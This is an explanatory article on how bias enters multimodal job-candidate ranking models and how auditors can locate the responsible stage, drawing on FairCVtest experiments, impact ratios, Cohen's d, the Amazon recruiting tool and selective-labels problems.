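# Where bias enters a multimodal candidate-ranking model, and how to find the stage responsible

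## How a multimodal model ranks candidates and how unequal rankings are measured

A multimodal candidate-ranking model is software that scores job applicants from several kinds of material (modalities) at once, such as the fields of a CV, a short biography, a photo or a recorded interview. Employers rank the applicants by score and shortlist those at the top.

Ranking models appeal to employers mostly because of the volume of applications. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, report that the average job posting draws more than 100 candidates. They divide hiring into sourcing (finding candidates), screening (narrowing them down), selection (interviews and offers) and evaluation of the people hired. The models described here are used mainly in screening, where a low score can end an application before anyone has looked at it.

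A multimodal model can rank women below men, or one ethnic group below another, even when neither sex nor ethnicity is an input. Both are protected attributes, which means the law forbids discrimination based on them. An employer who finds unequal rankings needs to know which step produced them, because changing the wrong step may not fix them.

### From application to shortlist

Someone applying for an accounting post might submit a CV, a short biography and a photo. *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (Peña, Serna and colleagues, 2023) describes a test model for this combination. The CV is the easiest input to handle and yields seven numbers between 0 and 1, for education, availability, previous experience, a letter of recommendation and three languages. A number that software computes from the raw material and passes to the ranking model is called a feature.

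An image network called ResNet-50 turns the photo into 2,048 numbers, and an extra layer reduces these to 20 to bring the number of photo features closer to the number of CV features. For the biography, a ready-made set of word vectors replaces each word with 300 numbers, and a second network condenses the sequence. An embedding is a list of features that a neural network computes from an image, a text or a recording. Nobody can tell what a given number in a face embedding stands for, so an auditor cannot check this stage by reading the values.

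Fusion is the step that combines the modalities. The test model joins all the features and passes them through a small network, with layers of 40 and 20 units, that outputs a single score between 0 and 1 for each applicant. Peña and colleagues scored 4,800 made-up applicants this way and shortlisted the 1,000 with the highest scores.

A recorded interview goes through the same steps with many more features. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, asked 511 college students to record answers of one to three minutes to six interview questions. Software transcribed the speech, and the researchers derived about 7,500 features of the words each student used, 125 of the voice (such as loudness) and 250 of the face and body. They averaged the features across the six answers, so each interview became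 one row of about 7,900 numbers. Transcription errors carry over into that row, where nothing marks them as errors.

None of this produces a useful score until someone has trained the model on earlier applicants for whom a recorded value exists. That value is the target, or label. In the interview study it was the average rating from at least three trained annotators; an employer might use recruiters' ratings or past hiring decisions. Where the quality of interest, such as ability, has never been recorded directly, the employer has to train on a proxy target that stands in for it. Training then adjusts the model's internal weights *w* to make this sum as small as possible:

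Σⱼ L( O(xⱼ | w), Tⱼ )

Here xⱼ stands for the features of applicant *j*, O for the model's score, T for the target and L for the loss, which measures the error between O and T. If the recruiters who supplied the ratings marked women down slightly, that markdown is part of T, and training will teach the model to reproduce it as far as the features allow.

Recent products often add steps before and after scoring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) describes a shift from ranked lists to workflows that search for candidates, compare them and sometimes act on the result. A candidate the search step misses gets no score. Zhao and Wei warn that judging such a system by its final output hides failures inside the pipeline, which is a good reason to audit simpler systems by stage too.

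### Four places where bias can enter

The division into stages comes from a diagram in *Bias in Multimodal AI* (Peña, Serna and colleagues, 2020), which marks the data, the preprocessing that produces features, the target, and the learning strategy (in practice, usually the loss). The 2020 diagram labels the learning strategy E, while the 2023 one labels it D. *Secondary Bounded Rationality* (Xiao, 2025) keeps the four stages and names a fault for each: historical hiring data may embed existing inequalities, feature generation may overlook cultural or contextual signals, the target may encode cognitive biases, and minimising the loss may perpetuate past biases.

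Neither version was tested experimentally across all four stages. Peña and colleagues concentrated on the target and the learning strategy, and Xiao's paper is a theoretical argument. Xiao's description of the feature stage is also too narrow for an audit, because features can both leave out relevant context and carry signs of sex or ethnicity that should play no part in the score.

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) gives a longer list of seven sources for machine learning in general. These sources map roughly onto the four stages as follows.

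| Stage | Nearest terms in Suresh and Guttag | What it could look like in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Historical bias (the world behind the data was unequal); representation bias (the sample has too few of some group) | Most past applicants in the records are men |
| Features | Measurement bias in the inputs | Transcription software makes more errors with some accents |
| Target | Measurement bias in the labels | Recruiters' ratings stand in for ability |
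| Loss | Learning bias (the training objective widens a gap); aggregation bias (one model for groups that need different treatment) | The largest group dominates the average error |
| Outside the four | Evaluation bias (the test data do not resemble the real applicants); deployment bias (people use the model differently from how its makers intended) | Recruiters treat a rough score as a verdict |

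Suresh and Guttag put faulty inputs and faulty labels in one category. Separating them helps an auditor, because checking a transcription tool against human transcripts is a different job from checking whether recruiters' ratings track ability. The four-stage scheme does not cover the last row. A sound score can still lead to bad decisions because, as Fabris and colleagues note, candidates below the top of a ranking risk going unseen and users come to rely too heavily on automated output.

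Two hypothetical cases from Suresh and Guttag show why it matters which stage introduces the bias. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, retrains the model, and it improves. Her co-worker, who is hiring laboratory technicians, has trained a model on résumés and human ratings, and it rates women as less suitable than men. He also adds many more women to the data, but the model's results don't change. The problem is in the human ratings, and the women he added were rated in the same way.

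They express the same point in symbols. Let *s* be the function that samples people from the population, and let *t* be the function that turns the quality of interest into a recorded label. Collecting more data changes *s*, but the new records still pass through *t*, so no amount of extra data corrects a fault in *t*.

The stages overlap. A past rejection can affect the data, if the employer kept no later record of that person, and it can also be the target that the model imitates. Fabris and colleagues also describe a loop in which harassment at work can shorten how long the affected groups stay in a job, and screening models then predict length of stay.

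Researchers disagree about whether the last stage belongs on the list. Booth and colleagues argue that a trained model that always maps the same features to the same prediction cannot itself be a source of bias. They place the source upstream, in the data, the tools that compute the features, or decisions by the people running the project. Suresh and Guttag count learning as a source, and they cite work in which training for privacy, or for a smaller model, reduced accuracy most on under-represented data. The two positions are closer than they look, because the choice of training objective is also a decision made by people. An auditor can accept that a trained model is not itself a source of bias and still ask whether a different loss function would have produced a different ranking.

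### What counts as bias

Booth and colleagues take their definition of bias from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. Bias is a systematic error in scores that affects one group differently from another. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which covers prejudice, lopsided samples and plain inaccuracy. A model that underrates everybody by the same amount is inaccurate but not biased by this definition.

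A measure is contaminated when it includes something irrelevant to the quality being measured, and deficient when it leaves out something relevant. Booth and colleagues give the example of a system, trained only on white people, that judges hireability from tone of voice and gesture. For other groups, the system is deficient because it lacks the patterns by which they show competence, and contaminated because it applies white speakers' patterns to them. A poor internet connection can also make a video interview a worse measure, and because bandwidth varies with income, this affects some applicants more than others.

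A difference between two groups' average scores does not by itself prove bias. An accurate tape measure will show that men are taller than women on average, and an accurate bookkeeping test will show a gap if more people in one group have studied bookkeeping. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the American reference work that Booth and colleagues follow, takes this position but treats group differences as a reason for closer scrutiny. The gap may still be unjust, and Suresh and Guttag's term "historical bias" covers cases where the data accurately describe an unequal world.

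Equal average scores don't prove that the model is unbiased. If one group is better qualified but the model underrates it, the two groups' averages can still be equal.

A model is biased in the psychometric sense if equally able people get systematically different scores depending on their group. Auditors cannot test this directly because nobody has a record of true ability. They do have the target, so the natural check is to compare the gap between groups in the model's scores with the gap in the target. This comparison can expose a distortion that arose between the target and the score, but not one that was already in the target, because both gaps contain it.

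### Selection rates, the four-fifths rule and Cohen's d

The usual way to measure unequal rankings starts from the shortlist. A group's selection rate is the number of its members on the shortlist divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio divides the lowest group's rate by the highest group's:

impact ratio = lowest selection rate / highest selection rate

If 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men make the shortlist, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. Comparing each group's share of the shortlist is equivalent to comparing selection rates only if the groups applied in equal numbers. For example, if women are 75% of applicants and 60% of the shortlist, they are selected at half the rate of men, even though they make up most of the shortlist.

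In the United States, a ratio below 0.8 fails the four-fifths rule of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination. Booth and colleagues describe a failure as *prima facie* evidence of discrimination, enough to support a claim until the employer answers it. The official standing of such guidance is now uncertain. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring. The ratio remains a useful measurement either way, and researchers outside the United States also use 0.8 as a benchmark.

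Cohen's d describes the scores themselves, before anyone cuts a shortlist. It is the difference between the two group means divided by the standard deviation:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / s

where *s* pools the spread within the two groups, weighted by their size. A *d* of 0.2 means that the averages lie a fifth of a standard deviation apart. By convention, values from 0.2 to 0.5 count as small to medium.

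In the interview study, *d* for men minus women was −0.11 in the annotators' ratings of hireability, a slight advantage for women, and −0.37 in the model's predictions. The model therefore widened the gap as measured in standard deviations. Booth and colleagues point out that the ratings ran from 1 to 7 and the predictions only from about 3 to 6. Part of the increase may come from this narrower spread, because a smaller standard deviation makes *d* larger for the same difference in points.

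They then shortlisted the top tenth. Ranking by the annotators' ratings selected men and women at equal rates, giving an impact ratio of 1.0. Ranking by the model's predictions selected 8% of men and 11% of women, a ratio of 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule.

That failure depends on a few people. The sample had roughly 317 women and 189 men competing for 51 places, and the reported rates correspond to about 36 women and 15 men on the shortlist. If two of the women's places had gone to men, the ratio would have been about 0.84 and the model would have passed. The study's other traits also suggest that the ratio is imprecise. Predicted openness had a *d* of −0.39, almost the same as hireability, but its impact ratio was 0.32. With normally distributed scores, a *d* of that size would give a ratio of about one half at this cut-off. An impact ratio from a short shortlist should therefore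 be reported with a margin of error.

### The same scores at different cut-offs

Even with unlimited data, the impact ratio depends on how long the shortlist is. The rows below show this for two groups of equal size whose scores are normally distributed with the same spread and whose means differ by *d* = 0.2. Only the cut-off changes from row to row.

| Applicants shortlisted | Selection rate, higher-scoring group | Selection rate, lower-scoring group | Impact ratio |
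|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 54.0% | 46.0% | 0.85 |
| Top tenth | 11.7% | 8.3% | 0.70 |
| Top hundredth | 1.26% | 0.74% | 0.59 |

The ratio drops below 0.8 when the employer shortlists fewer than about 32% of applicants. A vendor who tests the model with the top half selected can therefore report a pass, even though the same scores clearly fail for an employer who interviews only the top 1%.

The cause is the shape of the normal curve. If *c* is a score's distance above the midpoint between the two means, in standard deviations, the lower group's curve at *c* is e^(−0.2c) times as high as the other group's. The curves are equally high at the midpoint, but the lower group's is 0.77 times as high at the cut-off for the top tenth (c ≈ 1.29) and 0.63 times as high at the cut-off for the top hundredth (c ≈ 2.34). The impact ratio is even lower because it counts everyone beyond the cut-off, where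 the imbalance keeps growing.

Impact ratios from different studies can therefore rarely be compared directly, because they use different cut-offs. Booth and colleagues select the top tenth, and Peña and colleagues select about the top fifth. Cohen's *d* does not depend on the cut-off, so it is easier to compare between studies, but it detects only differences in means. If two groups have the same mean but one group's scores have a standard deviation 10% larger, *d* is zero, while the impact ratio is 1.0 at the top half, about 0.81 at the top tenth and about 0.55 at the top hundredth. This could easily happen in practice, because a model with less usable information about one group will tend to bunch that group's scores near the middle.

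Some researchers avoid choosing a single cut-off by using all of them. Fabris and colleagues describe one such measure, the normalised discounted cumulative Kullback-Leibler divergence (NDKL). At each rank, it compares the mix of groups from the top down to that rank with a desired mix, then adds up the differences, giving higher ranks more weight. The resulting single figure reflects the order within the shortlist, unlike the impact ratio, but an auditor cannot tell from it which group is behind. Over-representing a group lower down also makes the figure worse, even when that compensates the group for its absence at the top.

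A simpler option is to compute the impact ratio at many cut-offs and plot the results for each group. The auditor can then see which groups are selected at lower rates at the employer's cut-off, and how much the results would change if the shortlist were shorter.

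## A test pipeline with bias planted in its target

Selection rates and impact ratios can show that a ranking is unequal, but not which stage caused the inequality. With a real hiring model, an auditor usually cannot check whether they have blamed the right stage, because nobody knows how the applicants would have ranked without the bias. Peña and colleagues avoided this problem by building a hiring pipeline and adding the bias themselves. They called their dataset of invented applicants FairCVdb, and the models and test procedures built on it FairCVtest. The first version, from 2020, had photos but no biographies. Unless otherwise noted, the results below come from the fuller 2023 version.

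### The applicants and their scores

FairCVdb contains 24,000 profiles. Each combines a real face, a real biography from a different person, and made-up qualifications. The photos come from DiveFace, a collection of Flickr pictures that Morales, Fierrez and colleagues (2019) assembled in *SensitiveNets*. DiveFace has 4,000 people for each combination of two genders and three very broad ethnic groups: people with origins in East Asia, in sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia, and in Europe or the Americas.

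The biographies come from Common Crawl Bios, a set of nearly 400,000 biographies found online. Peña and colleagues chose 24,000 of them from ten occupations in four sectors, with as many women as men in each sector. They matched the biographies to the profiles by gender but not by ethnicity. Each biography has a "blind" version without names, pronouns or other explicit signs of gender.

The qualifications are the seven CV numbers described earlier, which Peña and colleagues call competencies. A further number, suitability, depends only on the applicant's sector. The score is a weighted sum:

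T = β + Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ + αₛS

Here xᵢ are the competencies, S is suitability, and the α's are weights that the researchers set after consulting a recruitment expert. β is a little random noise, so two equally qualified applicants can get slightly different scores. Neither gender nor ethnicity appears in this unbiased target, so the groups should score equally well on average.

To make a gender-biased target, Peña and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from every woman's score. For the ethnicity-biased target, they lowered one group's scores, raised another's by the same amount and left the third group's unchanged. In the earlier version of the data, described in *Symbolic AI for XAI* (Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues, 2020), the gap between men and women was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ethnic groups were separated by steps of 0.15. Group 3 gets the highest scores in that paper, but group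 1 does in the results of Peña and colleagues, so the group numbers below should not be taken to mean particular ethnicities.

The network described earlier trains on 19,200 profiles, and the other 4,800 form the test pool. The loss is the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the model's score and the target. The model can legitimately use the biography, because it reveals the applicant's sector and therefore their suitability. The photo has no bearing on the unbiased score.

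### Three ways of training the same network

| Set-up | Target | Face features | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Unbiased | Original | Original |
| Biased | With the penalty | Original | Original |
| Agnostic | With the penalty | Group information reduced | Blind version |

The Neutral and Biased set-ups differ only in the target, while Biased and Agnostic differ only in the inputs. No set-up combines an unbiased target with cleaned inputs, which limits how well comparing the three can separate the effects of the stages.

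The Agnostic face features come from SensitiveNets, a method that Morales and colleagues designed to protect privacy. It starts with the features of an ordinary face-recognition network and trains extra layers to convert them into new ones. Part of the training objective keeps photos of the same person close together and photos of different people apart, so the features remain useful for recognising faces. The other part is a penalty on gender information:

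log(1 + |0.9 − P(male)|)

P(male) is the probability of "male" that a separate gender detector computes from the new features. The penalty is zero when the detector outputs the same value, such as 0.9, for every face, because the output then doesn't depend on the person's gender. The researchers next retrain the detector on the new features to detect any remaining signs of gender, and repeat the process. They treat ethnicity the same way.

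Morales and colleagues found that the conversion reduced face-recognition accuracy only slightly, from 98.4% to 95.8%. A support-vector machine, a standard classifier that finds a boundary between groups, identified gender with 96.2% accuracy from the original features and 56.3% from the new ones, where guessing would give 50%. On a different collection of celebrity photos, its accuracy was still 67.3%. SensitiveNets therefore makes gender harder to identify from a face embedding but doesn't reliably remove that information.

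### What the shortlists show

Peña and colleagues reported the make-up of the top 1,000 for each set-up. Because the groups are almost exactly equal in size, dividing one group's share by another's gives the impact ratio.

| Set-up | Women on the shortlist | Gender impact ratio | Ethnic groups 1, 2 and 3 | Lowest ethnic impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 48.1% | 0.927 | 34.2%, 35.0%, 30.8% | 0.880 |
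| Biased | 27.1% | 0.372 | 50.8%, 30.4%, 18.8% | 0.370 |
| Agnostic | 47.2% | 0.894 | 36.7%, 32.7%, 30.6% | 0.834 |

These figures come from the paper's table, and the paper's text differs from it in places. For example, the text gives group 3's share in the Biased set-up as 21.6%, but the three shares add up to 100% only with the table's 18.8%. The text also describes the Agnostic shortlist as more evenly split by gender than the Neutral one, when it is slightly less even.

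That last difference is too small to matter. Even if gender had no effect on the scores, the number of women in a top 1,000 from this pool would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 14. The Neutral shortlist has 481 women and the Agnostic one 472, both within two standard deviations of 500. The Biased shortlist, with 271, is 16 standard deviations below 500.

An auditor who knew only the ratio of 0.372 would know that the ranking disadvantaged women, but not why. A fault in the features or a real difference in qualifications could produce the same ratio. Comparing the competencies of men and women would rule out a difference in qualifications here. Comparing the scores with the target would reveal a similar gap in both, but not whether the target is fair.

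In an experiment in the 2020 version, the biased target did not produce an unequal shortlist by itself. Peña and colleagues trained a network on penalised scores with only the competencies as input, and its top 100 contained 50 women. When they added face features, the number fell to 23, and when they supplied gender directly instead, it fell to 13. The model could reproduce the penalty only if some input contained information about gender. An equal shortlist is therefore no evidence that the target is sound. A vendor whose model uses only CV fields could train it on years of prejudiced ratings and pass every audit until it added photos, then fail the next one.

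A model's accuracy can also mislead an auditor. Petkova (2025), in *Gender and Ethnicity Bias Mitigation in Automatic Recruitment*, trained two models on the penalised scores, one with the original biographies and one with biographies stripped of signs of gender. Measured against the penalised scores, the first model had an average error of 0.018 and the second 0.043. Against the unbiased scores, their errors were almost the same, at 0.050 and 0.049. An employer who judged the models by how well they matched past ratings would choose the first, which put 23 women in its top 100, over the second, which put 44. The 2023 paper makes a similar point about training losses, but the losses it reports contradict its claim, so Petkova's figures are better evidence.

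A more direct check is to change only an applicant's group. *FairCVtest Demo* (Peña, Serna and colleagues, 2020) describes an interactive version in which the user sets the gender, ethnicity and skills of two applicants, chooses how much bias to plant, and compares the scores. This would show the penalty for a single pair, but still not whether the target or another stage introduced it.

### Comparing whole score distributions

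The researchers also used a measure that needs no cut-off, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It compares two distributions across the whole range of scores:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₛ P(s) · log( P(s) / Q(s) )

P(s) is the share of men whose score falls in a narrow band around *s*, and Q(s) is the share of women in the same band. If the two shares are equal in every band, each logarithm is zero and so is the divergence. It grows as the distributions move apart and has no upper limit. It is never negative, so it doesn't show which group scores higher. Swapping P and Q can change the result.

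The gender divergence was 0.019 in the Neutral set-up and 0.320 in the Biased one. For two normal distributions with the same spread, the divergence (with natural logarithms) equals half the square of Cohen's *d*, so 0.320 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.8, a large gap by the usual convention.

For ethnicity, Peña and colleagues averaged the divergences between the three pairs of groups, and got 0.023 for Neutral, 0.178 for Biased and 0.061 for Agnostic. In the Biased model, the divergence between groups 1 and 3 alone was 0.317, almost the same as between men and women. The average hides this and makes the model look less unfair on ethnicity than on gender, so an auditor should look at every pair.

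Small divergences are harder to interpret. The same conversion turns the Neutral figure of 0.019 into a *d* of about 0.2, which would mean an impact ratio of roughly 0.76 at this cut-off. The actual ratio was 0.93, so most of that divergence must come from something other than a gap between the averages. Some of it is probably chance, because random differences between two samples always push the measure above zero. An auditor can estimate how much by shuffling the gender labels among the applicants many times and calculating the divergence after each shuffle. Only a value well above the shuffled ones suggests a real difference.

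### What the probe can read

To test whether the network had picked up gender and ethnicity, Peña and colleagues took the 40 numbers produced by its first layer after fusion and trained probes to predict each attribute from them. These are the accuracies of the support-vector probe:

| Set-up | Gender (guessing: 50%) | Ethnicity (guessing: 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 65.0% | 54.1% |
| Biased | 89.5% | 76.4% |
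| Agnostic | 54.1% | 48.9% |

The paper reports 54.1% both for gender in the Agnostic set-up and for ethnicity in the Neutral one. Its figures for another type of probe, a random forest, are also the same in both places, so one pair may be a copying error. A third type, a small neural network, gave 52.9% and 50.3% respectively, so the true values are unlikely to be far from those reported.

A probe can predict gender from the Neutral model's internal features noticeably better than guessing would, yet the model's shortlist is as evenly split between men and women as chance allows. The gender information had no visible effect on the ranking. A probe can therefore show that a model could treat men and women differently, but an auditor needs another test to show whether it actually does so.

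The Biased and Neutral networks had the same inputs, but the probe predicted gender with 89.5% accuracy from the Biased network and 65.0% from the Neutral one. Once gender helped to predict the target, training made it more prominent inside the network. Auditors of a real model would have only the higher figure, with nothing to compare it to. If they can retrain the model, they could get a rough baseline by training the same network on a target unrelated to gender.

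The low figure for the Agnostic model describes one layer of one network, so it doesn't show that the inputs are free of gender information. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) used nine text models to embed the blind biographies from the same dataset. Classifiers given these embeddings and the CV fields identified gender correctly between 74.5% and 80.2% of the time, with the highest accuracy coming from a large commercial OpenAI model's embeddings. Occupation may be one of the remaining clues, since the dataset has equal numbers of men and women in healthcare as a whole, but not necessarily among nurses or surgeons. A vendor who switches to a better text model could therefore reintroduce gender information into a pipeline that had passed a probe.

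### Why ethnicity was harder to remove

Cleaning the inputs left the gender probe performing close to chance, but the ethnicity probe still performed well above it. A small ethnic gap also remained in the scores. Peña and colleagues attribute this to cleaning only the face features, while the competencies still act as a weak proxy for ethnicity.

That explanation fits poorly with how they made the data. Ortega and colleagues state that the competencies in the 2020 version do not depend on gender or ethnic group, apart from two attributes later linked to gender. When Peña and colleagues trained the 2020 network on ethnicity-biased scores with only the competencies as input, the three ethnic groups made up 32%, 34% and 34% of the top 100. On the newer data, Swati, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024), in *Exploring Fusion Techniques in Multimodal AI-Based Recruitment*, found that a model using only the CV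 fields gave closely matching scores across ethnic groups, and that one using only photos showed the strongest bias.

The face features are a more likely source. In the original tests of SensitiveNets, a classifier still identified ethnicity 54.1% of the time after the conversion. The method removed 86% of the classifier's advantage over guessing for gender, but only 68% for ethnicity. The biographies probably contributed little, because the researchers had matched them to the profiles without regard to ethnicity. Petkova found that cleaning them did not significantly reduce the ethnic bias.

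There is also some evidence against this reading. In the 2020 version, a model with cleaned face features produced a top 100 split 35%, 30% and 35%, with a divergence close to that of the unbiased models. A shortlist of 100 is too short to reveal a small leak, but the low divergence suggests that the cleaned faces had little effect in that model. Running one probe on the cleaned face features and another on the competencies would settle the question.

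### Later tests with other language models

The 2023 network's text processing was already dated when the study appeared. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (Peña, Fierrez and colleagues, 2025) repeated the gender experiment without photos, using BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models from 2018 and 2019. The biography alone was enough to reproduce the penalty. Training on penalised scores gave impact ratios of 0.44 and 0.49 in the top 500, compared with more than 0.91 for both models after training on unbiased scores.

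They also measured recall, the share of the best applicants by unbiased score who reach the model's shortlist. With BERT, the biased target cut women's recall from 79.6% to 54.8% and raised men's from 76.8% to 87.6%. Overall recall fell from 78.2% to 71.2%, so the employer also lost good candidates. An auditor of a real system could not calculate this recall because they would not have the unbiased scores.

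The same study compared two ways to repair the model without correcting the target. In the first, the researchers identified the words that most influenced the score, masked those that pointed to gender, and retrained the model. The masked words included "husband", as well as "children" and "family", which were influential for women but not for men in the same sector. With BERT, this raised the impact ratio to 0.97 and overall recall to 75.4%. The second method trained the network to make gender hard to predict from one of its hidden layers. It reached a higher recall, 83.0%, but a lower impact ratio, 0.85, so the choice between the methods depends on how much imbalance is acceptable in exchange for a more accurate shortlist.

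Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys found that blind biographies raised the number of women in the top 100 for all nine of their text models, from between 19 and 25 to between 40 and 48. All nine results were still below 50, even though the researchers had chosen the model settings partly to make men's and women's scores similar. Chance could explain any one of these shortfalls, since the standard deviation for a shortlist of this length is about 5. Together they suggest that some of the penalty remained, but all nine models were tested on the same applicants, so the results are not independent.

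### What the planted bias leaves out

In FairCVdb, any sizeable difference between the groups' scores must be bias, because the qualifications are independent of group. Among real applicants, education and experience differ between groups, partly because of past discrimination, so an auditor has to decide which differences the employer may take into account. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) argues that adding demographic details to résumés by hand can disrupt the realistic relationships between attributes, and builds 60,800 résumés from American population statistics to preserve them. *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo, 2025) models 1,730 artificial CVs on real ones donated by people in Europe. The artificial CVs have no names or photos, so they are of little use for testing a multimodal model.

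The method of matching biographies also makes ethnicity unrealistically hard to detect in the text. In a real application, the biography and the photo belong to the same person, and the places, schools and organisations in the text may well reveal their background.

The uniform penalty makes the bias unusually easy to repair. Every woman loses the same amount, so a model that cannot tell who is a woman can do little except lower everyone's score slightly, which leaves the order unchanged. Recruiters may be less consistent. If they gave women less credit than men for each year of experience, a model trained without any signs of gender would still learn to give everyone too little credit for experience, and would underrate experienced applicants of both sexes.

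Finally, Peña and colleagues added bias only to the target. The CV fields are equally accurate for every group, and men and women appear in equal numbers. Every applicant has a score, whereas an employer has no record of how the people it rejected would have done in the job.

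## Auditing data collection: who is in the records and whose outcomes are known

An audit of data collection checks which people appear in the training data and for which of them the employer knows an outcome, such as a hiring decision or a later performance rating.

Sometimes the records are accurate but describe an unequal past. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of records from a university with a climate hostile to women. A model trained on them would learn that women perform less well. More records from the same university would not correct this, but records from several universities, along with students' ratings of their experience at each, would let a model learn that the hostile climate goes with the lower performance.

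The sample can also differ from today's applicants. An employer that used to recruit from two local colleges and now advertises nationally has plenty of records, but few about people like its current applicants.

The remaining fault is that employers know how people perform in a job only if they hired them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty in the courts, where nobody can observe whether a defendant would return for trial unless the judge grants bail. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system then come from the decision process it is supposed to improve.

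### The Amazon recruiting tool

The best-known case of biased hiring records involves an experimental tool at Amazon that gave candidates one to five stars. Dastin (2018) described it in the Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on interviews with five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés.

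By 2015 Amazon had realised that its recruiting tool did not treat men and women alike when rating candidates for technical jobs. The models had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They also marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon edited the models to treat the college names and the word "women's" neutrally, but could not be sure that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways.

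Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

A mostly male sample is not enough to make a model prefer men, although that is the usual explanation. Suppose the records cover 900 men and 100 women, and half of each group succeeded. A model that predicts success should estimate 50% for both. The estimate for women is less precise, with a standard error of 5 percentage points compared with less than 2 for men, but it is not biased downward.

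For a model to learn a penalty for "women's", something must make women's résumés count as worse. Women might have had lower recorded outcomes, or the training might have rewarded similarity to past résumés. Dastin does not report what outcome the models predicted, so it is unclear from the public account whether the sample or the target caused the penalty.

### An experiment with faulty samples

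Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, directly tested the effect of a faulty sample. They asked roughly 400 machine-learning engineers to each write a program that predicts people's maths scores from the biographical details on a job application. About 80% of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp and the rest were freelancers. Each program made predictions for the same 20,000 people, which gave 8.2 million predictions.

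The maths scores came from the OECD's international survey of adult skills. The survey tested a representative sample, so the researchers knew the true scores even for the kinds of people they left out of the training data.

They assigned the engineers at random to four groups. One group received representative data, and the other three received data with a realistic selection fault. The trial's registration by Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019), also titled *Biased Programmers?*, describes the faulty data as a "dataset of convenience" of people who fit the stereotype of who is good at maths. One of these three groups got no further help, another got a reminder that the data might be biased, and the third got the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting for sample selection.

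In an experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, biased predictions came mostly from biased training data. The study found no evidence that women, engineers from minorities, or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. Reminding engineers about possible bias made predictions more accurate, but mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. A technical guide to reducing bias helped the engineers who understood it to do so. Most did not understand it, and their programs performed worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

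About a third of the benefit of representative data came from the engineers' behaviour, because they worked longer and responded more to incentives when they had better data. An employer that buys better data and asks its engineers for a new model will therefore see the combined effect of the data and the engineers' behaviour. An auditor can measure the effect of the data alone by running the same training code on the old and new datasets.

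The published summary does not give the size of the bias in points, so the experiment is more useful for ranking the causes of bias than for estimating its size. The engineers also used only tabular data. Photos or recordings might reveal more about the people missing from a sample, or they might introduce new errors.

### A higher bar makes a group look better among the hired

Selective labels can also distort a model in a less obvious direction. Suppose an employer interviews two equally able groups of 100 applicants, A and B, all with identical CVs. The interviewer's impression of each applicant predicts performance, but nobody records it. The employer holds group B to a higher standard.

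| Interviewer's impression | Applicants in each group | Would perform well | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30 | 24 | Hired | Hired |
| Middling | 30 | 15 | Hired | Rejected |
| Weak | 40 | 8 | Rejected | Rejected |

In each group, 47 people would perform well. The employer hires 60 people from group A, of whom 39 do well, and 30 from group B, of whom 24 do well. Group B looks better among the hired because only its strongest candidates got in. What a model learns from these records depends on how its makers treat the people who were rejected:

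| What the model learns from | Prediction for group A | Prediction for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of the people hired | 65% | 80% |
| Hiring decisions for all applicants | 60% | 30% |
| Performance, counting everyone rejected as a failure | 39% | 24% |
| True rate, which the employer cannot see | 47% | 47% |

The model in the top row ranks everyone in group B above everyone in group A, reversing the employer's prejudice. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this bias reversal and prove more generally that the more prejudiced the manager is, the more such a model favours the group held to the higher standard. The models in the next two rows reproduce the prejudice. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, describe both of those approaches as common in screening software, so an auditor needs to ask the vendor which records it used and what value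 it gave to rejected applicants.

The reversed bias is still a problem. If the employer acts on the 80% prediction and hires group B applicants without the old interview filter, only 47% of them will do well. The prediction for group A is also too high, but by 18 points rather than 33, so group B will seem to have fallen further short of expectations.

The proof also assumes that managers have useful information that the data lack, that the employer measures performance without bias, and that the model can tell the groups apart. Without any information about group, the model in the top row would predict 70% for everybody, since 63 of the 90 people hired did well. A multimodal model may infer the group from a photo or biography. Rambachan and Roth show that if the other features reveal the group only partly, the gap in predictions can move in either direction.

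If the model also receives a recording whose features perfectly capture the interviewer's impression, it can learn that strong candidates succeed 80% of the time in both groups. It has outcomes for middling candidates only from group A, so its predictions for those in group B rely on the assumption that they would succeed at the same rate. It has no outcomes for weak candidates from either group.

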